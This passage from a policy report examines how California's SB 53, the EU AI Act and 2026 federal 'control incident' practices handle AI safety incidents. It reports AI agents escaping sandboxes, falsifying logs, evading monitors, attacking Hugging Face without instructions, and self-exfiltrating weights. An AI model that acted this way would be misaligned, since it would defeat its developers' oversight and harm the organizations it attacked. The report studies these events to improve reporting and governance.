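- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

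A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

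Legislators considered misalignment. They described an unsupervised cyberattack and a model that escapes its developer's control, both of which happened in July, but they set the level of damage that triggers reporting far above the damage to Hugging Face.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state can impose fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to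 report, but only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the governor an annual report that combines information about the incidents without identifying the companies.

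### How the definition became narrower

The bill was broader two months before it passed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, includes the bill's definition at that time and the committee's proposed changes.

| Type of incident | July 2025 bill, with proposed changes | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
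| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception | Any deception to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Dangerous capability | A model reaches one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Not included |

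By September, legislators had restricted some of these classes to actual harm. The same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the September hearing, lists this among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law.

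California's legislators first wrote a reporting rule that covered some harmless events, then gave up much of it to get a bill passed. They seem to have relied on harm as the trigger more because of bargaining than because of a habit of thinking about misuse. The American nuclear planners, by contrast, left fire out because they had built their methods around blast.

The opponents had some reasonable objections, but legislators could have addressed them without requiring that someone be hurt before an incident had to be reported. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain what developers sent to Cal OES. Longer deadlines, smaller fines and better security could have dealt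 with these problems.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share California's definition, so an event that falls outside it is excluded in all three states. The reporting deadlines may differ (New York's bill, as of September 2025, gave developers 72 hours), but a shorter deadline doesn't help if the event isn't reportable.

The European Union also starts from harm, but its definition is wider. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

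- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to require a report under the EU AI Act, and the Act sets no $1 billion threshold for property damage. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would also have covered incidents that "might have led" to harm. European legislators excluded most near misses by dropping those words from the final Act, much as California's legislators did in their own law.

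The Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of the general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines. OpenAI has signed this voluntary code, which dates from July 2025 and which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

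| What happened | Deadline for the first report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be incomplete because the developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These later reports largely address the business groups' complaint about facts that emerge late.

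The Code differs most from the American laws in how it treats a model that copies out its own weights. It calls this "self-exfiltration" and groups it with theft of the weights by an outsider, as a cybersecurity breach. In California, a developer would have to report it only if someone was injured or if the event met all the conditions for deception. The EU Act itself, however, does not include cybersecurity breaches among its four harms. A developer could therefore argue that a model that copied itself without hurting anyone had not caused a "serious incident", so the Code's five-day deadline never applied.

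The European rules also seem unlikely to have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Act excludes models that a developer uses for research or development before putting them on the market, and nearly all the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. OpenAI would have had a weaker case for leaving out the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### The Hugging Face incident under SB 53

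Nobody was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this rules out every class of incident except deception. They break that class into three requirements and find that the attack may have met some of them, but probably not all at once.

One requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena saw arguments on both sides. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but perhaps they were just using every available means, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. A month later, the outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified their logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer,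 and that a scorer is not one of the company's "controls or monitoring".

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment. Some of the earlier warning signs came from a training run, which isn't an evaluation.

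The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. An incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than one with mass casualties. One could reasonably argue that the incident still qualifies, because the law requires only an increase in risk, and the agents had both evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision. But someone would still have to show that this made a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely, and there is no agreed way to do that.

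An event is much less likely to trigger a duty to report when it must meet all three requirements. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer put the chances of meeting them at 70%, 80% and 30%, and treated them as independent. The chance of meeting all three would be only about 17%. An event could therefore seem to meet most of the requirements and still fall outside the law.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer needs the results of an investigation to know whether it has to report. Officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, without the details a report is supposed to provide.

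#### What California's officials decided

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told state legislators at an August 10 hearing on the attack that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026) reported his statement in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Snow's reading is defensible, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI released its technical report and the outside investigators released their findings on falsified logs. Cal OES does not seem to have changed its position since. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The spokesperson was right about that, but treated the attack as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, even though a company's own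 models had carried it out without instructions. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents, disclosed later by Anthropic and Meta, in which their systems had broken into outside organizations.

The July 2025 version of the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack. It did not require that deception demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, so the falsified logs might have been enough. It also counted property damage from a loss of control, and the committee wanted to include intangible property, which might have covered the private code that the agents downloaded. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4. By then the company had made its role public. The state would have gained more from hearing about the agents' escapes in May and June, but even the broader bill might not have covered those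 unless OpenAI had recognized them as deception.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill's list of possible safety incidents included autonomous behavior that no user had requested, which fits the attack well. But it too required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

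### Reports that don't require harm

SB 53 also requires some reporting that doesn't depend on harm. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a single online portal for these summaries and for incident reports. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

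This is much more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI. Agents there had reached the internet by late May, and an internal team had noticed. A careful assessment of internal risk that summer should have mentioned it, and the state could have learned of the problem before anyone attacked Hugging Face.

Whether it would have worked in practice is much less certain. The law requires a summary of any assessment a developer makes but sets no minimum standards for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules can reward a company for assessing its models less rigorously, or not at all. In early July, even OpenAI's incident-response leaders didn't know about the agents' notes, so a summary could easily have omitted those notes.

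Cal OES also can't share these summaries as freely as incident reports. The provision that lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government doesn't mention the summaries, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The July 2025 bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments. Now outsiders can't see whether OpenAI sent one for the spring of 2026, or what it contained. Arnold and Llerena think this secrecy is misplaced, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most useful source of information on national security threats, which states are poorly equipped to handle alone.

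Employees can also report before any harm occurs. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It does not protect contractors, such as outside testers. It is also unclear what a report would lead to. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

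### The dispute over compliance

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the leading companies' models met the incident thresholds when the law passed. Compliance would therefore be hard to judge from an absence of incident reports, since a company with nothing to report and a company hiding an incident would both file none.

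The published frameworks are easier to check. SB 53 lets a large developer write its own framework but requires the developer to follow it. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a framework in May in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

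OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. That answer might be adequate for cyberattacks, which the older framework covers. It is weaker for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. Only the attorney general can ask a court to impose a fine.

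### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The company had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from circumventing a developer's own security.

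The word "could" means the monitoring would cover dangerous conduct before anyone suffered harm. It would also apply to models that nobody outside the company had used. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed that part because many policymakers are still unfamiliar with the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

But the proposal has two gaps. The passage Engadget quotes requires developers to monitor their models but doesn't mention reporting what they find to the state. It also defines a serious incident by the threat to another organization. In May and June, agents were leaving one another notes and trying to escape OpenAI's own systems. A developer could reasonably say this threatened nobody else's data, and so treat the best early warnings as outside the definition. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked on August 3 for a simpler rule, which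 would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

OpenAI made its proposal in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that it could pass in time. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do, which suggests that the state had not fixed the problem by then.

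Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Legislature would have to change itself.

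SB 53 also allows Cal OES to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if it is about as strict or stricter. The "control incident" definition that US agencies issued in October 2026 might one day serve as that standard. But each developer would still choose whether to use it, and a company that wanted to report as little as possible would have no reason to choose a broader standard.

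## Incident reporting triggered by behavior

A behavior trigger requires a report when an AI system acts in a specified way, whether or not it harms anyone. Under such a rule, California might have learned in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, more than a month before they attacked Hugging Face. The state's clause on deception is too narrow to guarantee such a report, but in October three federal agencies published a broader definition and asked developers to report voluntarily. Aviation authorities have collected reports of harmless events for half a century, so they have faced many of the same problems.

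### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a program for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 annually in recent years.

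NASA staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not found that person in violation during the previous five years.

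The system has known limits. Reporting is voluntary, so reports about a hazard may rise only because more people have heard of it. NASA doesn't verify most of what it receives, and once staff have removed a name, nobody can ask that person follow-up questions. NASA also can't order an airline or airport to fix anything. The reports can still reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, even if they can't show how common it is.

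Governments investigate the most serious near misses themselves. Annex 13, the investigation standard of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, covers incidents in which an accident was highly probable, such as near collisions between aircraft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites Annex 13's no-blame principle as a precedent for AI. The United States has no such investigator for AI. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

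Aviation is an imperfect model. A pilot who reports a mistake usually knows what happened, while a developer may have to read thousands of transcripts to find out. Companies worry about customers, investors and lawsuits, not just the one regulator a pilot wants protection from. Most importantly, investigators have studied enough crashes to know which near misses tend to come before them. Nobody knows the equivalent for AI agents, so it is much harder to say which harmless actions are worth reporting.

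### What counts as a control incident

The October definition comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On October 16, 2026, the three agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. They call AI "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term, ExecutiveGov reported.

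The agencies' main new concept is the "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, an event must meet these conditions:

- One or more AI agents took a significant action.
- The action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it.
- The action compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The limit can be implicit.

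A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies' examples go well beyond hacking. They include an agent moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outsiders, making an unauthorized payment or exploiting a weakness that a person left by mistake.

These classifications don't depend on whether anyone was harmed or what the agent wanted. The July attack on Hugging Face was a control incident because nobody had told the agents to attack it, whatever they were looking for there. The failed attempt to leave the sandbox on May 8 was arguably a near miss, and the agents' later access to the internet was probably a control incident in itself.

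The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that an agent reads, and the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. The exclusion makes sense because responders to an attack need to find the attacker and fix the vulnerability, while an uninstructed action may mean that something is wrong with the model's training. It also keeps misuse from being counted as evidence of misalignment.

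### The ten practices

The agencies arranged the practices in five stages:

| Stage | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | **1.** Give agents only the access they need, route network traffic through a monitored gateway and build ways to stop agents quickly. **2.** Rehearse incidents, score their severity, bring in outside auditors and start or resume work only when senior leaders accept the risk. |
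| Detect | **3.** Monitor the agents' reasoning and actions, the software that runs them, and the machines and network they use. **4.** Test the monitors and keep agents from reaching them or their logs. |
| Respond | **5.** Preserve the model's weights, its environment and its logs, including actions that controls rejected. **6.** Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials they obtained and remove any way back in. |
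| Recover | **7.** Verify that containment works before restarting. |
| Report | **8.** Tell affected parties, including those whose systems the agents only passed through. **9.** Notify the government. **10.** Share information with the public where appropriate. |

Several of these practices address mistakes that OpenAI made before and during the July attack. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the agents got out again the next day. Under the seventh practice, a developer would check that its stronger controls could have caught the earlier incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. The fifth practice includes having people verify key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family, which would ease the doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the July transcripts.

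The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" after an incident during training. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model might learn to avoid the monitor rather than follow the rule. The recovery procedure should therefore neither reinforce the behavior nor make it harder to detect.

CISA said the voluntary practices are intended for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This focus is useful because laws based on harm are least likely to cover these systems. However, the practices give less help to the organizations that agents break into, as the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar's *NIST published the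 script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He estimates that about half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The gap he describes is real, though he sells security services to such organizations.

Developers should first file any legally required reports, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. They can then voluntarily tell NIST's AI center and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near misses. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the AI agents did without permission, why they did it, and which systems they compromised.

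### From hacked computers to agents that hack

NIST adapted the practices from its guidance on responding to computer security incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces that guidance to 1991. The current version is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into someone else's computers.

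NIST staff had not settled on this approach in the spring. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*: attacks on AI systems and "AI-induced incidents". The second category included both misuse and malfunctions such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But their working definition required that the system had caused harm, so a harmless escape from a sandbox would not have qualified. Five months later, after several break-ins, the agencies had a definition that didn't require harm.

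Cybersecurity made that step easier because its definition of an incident already covered events that caused no harm. The definition Raunak and Cihon used for attacks on AI includes anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Security teams respond to a stolen password before anyone uses it. The agencies could likewise respond to an AI agent's behavior before it causes harm, using familiar measures such as preserving logs and revoking credentials.

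This is largely conversion, since the agencies used established procedures for a new purpose without waiting for a new law. It also involves some layering. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main guidance into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The road map sets no deadlines.

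Conversion was probably easier because the practices are voluntary, so few companies have reason to oppose them. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's prediction that conversion needs weak opposition. California's broader definition, which came with fines, met much stronger resistance.

The old procedures don't fit every incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks like NIST's do not adequately cover uncontrollable abnormal behavior or decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. An organization that can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than it needs to. Participants in the May workshop pointed out that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services. They also said that investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same situation.

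### Five hard cases

Some researchers define an AI incident by its effects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from universities and companies in several countries, counts any event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. This definition is broader than one that covers only deaths and injuries, but an event still counts only if it harms someone.

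The table applies three definitions to five invented events. The harm trigger is a simple rule that requires a report of any death or injury.

| Event | Harm trigger | Control-incident definition | Effects-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company without instructions; nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes, if the company loses property or the agents infringe someone's rights |
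| A model deceives its developer, but only in a test of whether it will | No | Unclear | No |
| Text hidden in a web page makes an agent send private files to a stranger | No | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent tries to leave its sandbox and a control stops it | No | Near miss, if the risk was foreseeable or imminent | No |
| A medical chatbot gives the wrong dose and a patient dies | Yes | No, unless the chatbot also broke its operator's limits | Yes |

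A behavior trigger can't replace a harm trigger, because a product can kill someone while staying within its limits. California's law probably wouldn't cover the fatal error either, since it includes individual deaths only when they result from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights.

The deception test is unclear because its result depends on how the testers set it up. If they told the model to deceive them, the action was instructed. If they only gave it an opportunity, the action was not instructed, but the only control the model defeated may have been a simulated one. A developer could reasonably decide not to report that, even though it might be an early sign of how the model would behave elsewhere.

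The hidden-text case shows a problem with excluding attacks from a reporting rule. Investigators often can't tell at first whether an agent acted on its own. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays this objection from an article sponsored by an identity-security company. Hugging Face had thousands of logged actions from the July attack and still took it for misuse. If a rule applied only to uninstructed actions, a developer could delay its report by saying it was still looking for an attacker. It would be safer to require a report based on what the agent did and let investigators classify the cause later.

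#### Who instructed the agent?

The agencies' definition does not depend on whether a model meant to deceive anyone, but people can still disagree about what the operator told the model to do. Scientific American quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, on the summer's incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

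Her argument fits some incidents better than others. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was supposed to find a hidden "flag" in a practice environment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on which systems it could enter. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic could say that Claude followed its instructions. A regulator could reply that any such test implicitly forbids attacking strangers' computers, and that Claude continued after its own reasoning had identified a problem.

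The July attack is harder to explain as obedience. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but the agents acknowledged that this attack was outside their assignment. Some joined after reading other agents' messages. The definition covers groups of agents, so messages within a group probably don't count as outside instructions, though a developer could argue that they do.

### How many reports would there be?

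A behavior trigger could overwhelm a small state office with reports, depending heavily on the threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's agents carry out one million runs a day, one run in 10,000 includes an unsanctioned action, and one in 100 of those actions is significant. A rule covering every unsanctioned action would require about 100 reports a day, while a rule covering only significant ones would require about one.

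1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 unsanctioned actions a day

100 × 1/100 = 1 report a day

A small office could read one report a day from each of several developers. If it required reports on all 100 actions a day, it would receive 36,500 a year from a single company, more than a third of what NASA receives from American aviation. The meaning of "significant" matters almost as much, because a cautious lawyer who applied it to one action in ten would send ten reports a day.

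The developer would do most of the work, because it has to find the 100 actions among a million runs. If its monitor caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 999,900 runs, it would raise about 10,100 alarms a day, and about one in 100 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the developer would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the total to about 200 alarms a day, roughly half of them real. Improving the monitor would therefore save far more effort than narrowing the reporting rule.

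Observed rates vary widely with the conditions. UK AISI found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July, or about 8%, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. But UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the 8% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Lebanon24 reports, second-hand, six incidents in 141,006 evaluations at another, unnamed laboratory, or about one in 23,500.

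Officials also have to decide how to count incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. European financial regulators require banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Their version would also catch a pattern of events that each look too small to report.

### The incentive not to look

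Requiring developers to report the incidents they discover gives them a reason to look less carefully. A company with good monitoring will have more to report than one with poor monitoring, so it may look more dangerous. Detection is already slow. TechRadar's article lists a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went unnoticed for 72 days, and a breach of an Australian government system that OpenAI disclosed to Australia after 84 days. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim may have little evidence left by the time it hears from the developer.

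Reporting can also create legal trouble. The National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to influence what plaintiffs demand in lawsuits. It notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, which can keep some internal investigations out of court. California sued OpenAI one month after the practices appeared. A company lawyer who compared developers' position with that of pilots would have good reason to advise against voluntarily reporting near misses.

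The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a reporting duty, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The first warning is reasonable, since companies will share less with each other if every conversation might create a legal obligation. But the forum's own sharing covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with examples such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. None of these categories clearly covers a model that gets around its developer's controls on its own.

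A waiver of penalties like the FAA's would encourage reports, but Congress or a state legislature would have to decide what it covered. Waiving fines for a near miss that a developer reported promptly seems easy to defend, but shielding the developer from a lawsuit by a company that its agents had attacked would be much harder, because the victim would bear the cost.

### Aggregate reports and severity scales

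Regulators could deal with the volume and the incentive by asking for regular totals as well as individual reports. In the invented example, a developer would send about 30 reports of significant events a month, plus a summary of the 3,000 unsanctioned actions. The summary would need to include the number of runs and the share that the developer monitored, because otherwise the developer could reduce its total by monitoring fewer agents.

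An auditor could also test how many incidents the developer's monitoring misses. Suppose the auditor secretly plants 50 staged incidents and the developer's staff find 40. If they find real incidents at the same rate, finding 80 would suggest that about 100 occurred. The true number could be higher, because staged incidents are probably easier to find than those a capable model tries to hide. Even so, a developer with poor monitoring could no longer present a low count as proof of safety.

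Gomez and colleagues also suggest using totals the way banks do, mainly for continuing harms such as chatbots that worsen users' mental health. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses rise beyond a set tolerance. This approach could also work for minor unsanctioned actions. A sudden rise after a new model's release would be worth investigating even if no single action was serious. Developers would need to count the same things in the same way, which they don't yet do.

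For individual events, officials need a scale that doesn't depend only on damage. Gomez and colleagues tested eight escalation criteria on ten incidents. Some of the triggers, such as loss of developer control, required no harm. Five incidents reached the highest level, which called for international coordination. Two produced a lower-level alert, and three led to no action. An incident in which an autonomous agent acted strategically against its developer's intentions produced only an alert. That may be the right response to a single contained event, but a country that acted only at the highest level would have missed this case.

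In another case, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents caused harm rated 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but the harm could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the database. A scale that recorded only actual harm would have hidden that difference. Reports of control incidents would be more useful if they recorded how many safeguards the agent got past, whether it tried to conceal its actions, and what stopped it. An agent that gets past four safeguards before the fifth stops it is more worrying than one that stops at the first, even if neither has hurt anyone.

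## Using misuse tests to assess misalignment

Governments also test AI models, hoping to find dangers before they show up in incident reports. Most of these tests are for misuse, but in 2026 misuse tests produced some of the best evidence of misalignment so far, largely by accident. In several of them, agents attacked real organizations.

### How a misuse test works

UK AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, follows the usual steps. Testers first choose a threat, here an attacker who wants to control the research computers of a well-defended company.

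They then build a task that resembles it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months on a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. UK AISI had planted a route to the target in earlier tests, but in this one a model had to find its own.

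Next, testers remove safeguards. UK AISI tested the models without the filters that block hacking in the public versions, to measure the models' underlying ability.

Testers then try to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, several attempts and plenty of computing time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI has found that raising the usual compute limits changes which tasks an agent can solve, so a test that stops early may underestimate what a model can do.

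Finally, testers compare the model with people. UK AISI grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. Its expert tasks call for up to ten years of experience, and a model first completed one in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended, and the simulation had no security staff to respond to the attacks. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

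### Ability and inclination

None of this shows whether GPT-6.2 Astra would attack a company if nobody asked it to. That requires a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do without being asked. Capability testers can tell the model what they want, but a model that deceives people on request has shown only that it can. Propensity testers therefore have to set a task, leave an opportunity to misbehave and see what the model does.

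OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. This shows that OpenAI can't rely completely on those monitors, but not whether the model would ever try to evade them on its own.

Capability tests also have a natural threshold. For example, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking, and must add protections, once the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. There is no agreed threshold for propensity. A model that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 may be acceptable if it summarizes documents, but not if it can change the code that trains its successor.

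Low rates of misbehavior are also expensive to verify. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 10,000, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs would be (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 runs. Testers would therefore need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. At Zero Energy's $168 a run, this would cost about $5 million for a single scenario.

### How capability limits the risk

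Capability results are still relevant to misalignment, because a model can't carry out an attack that is beyond its abilities. The chance that it does so unasked is

chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

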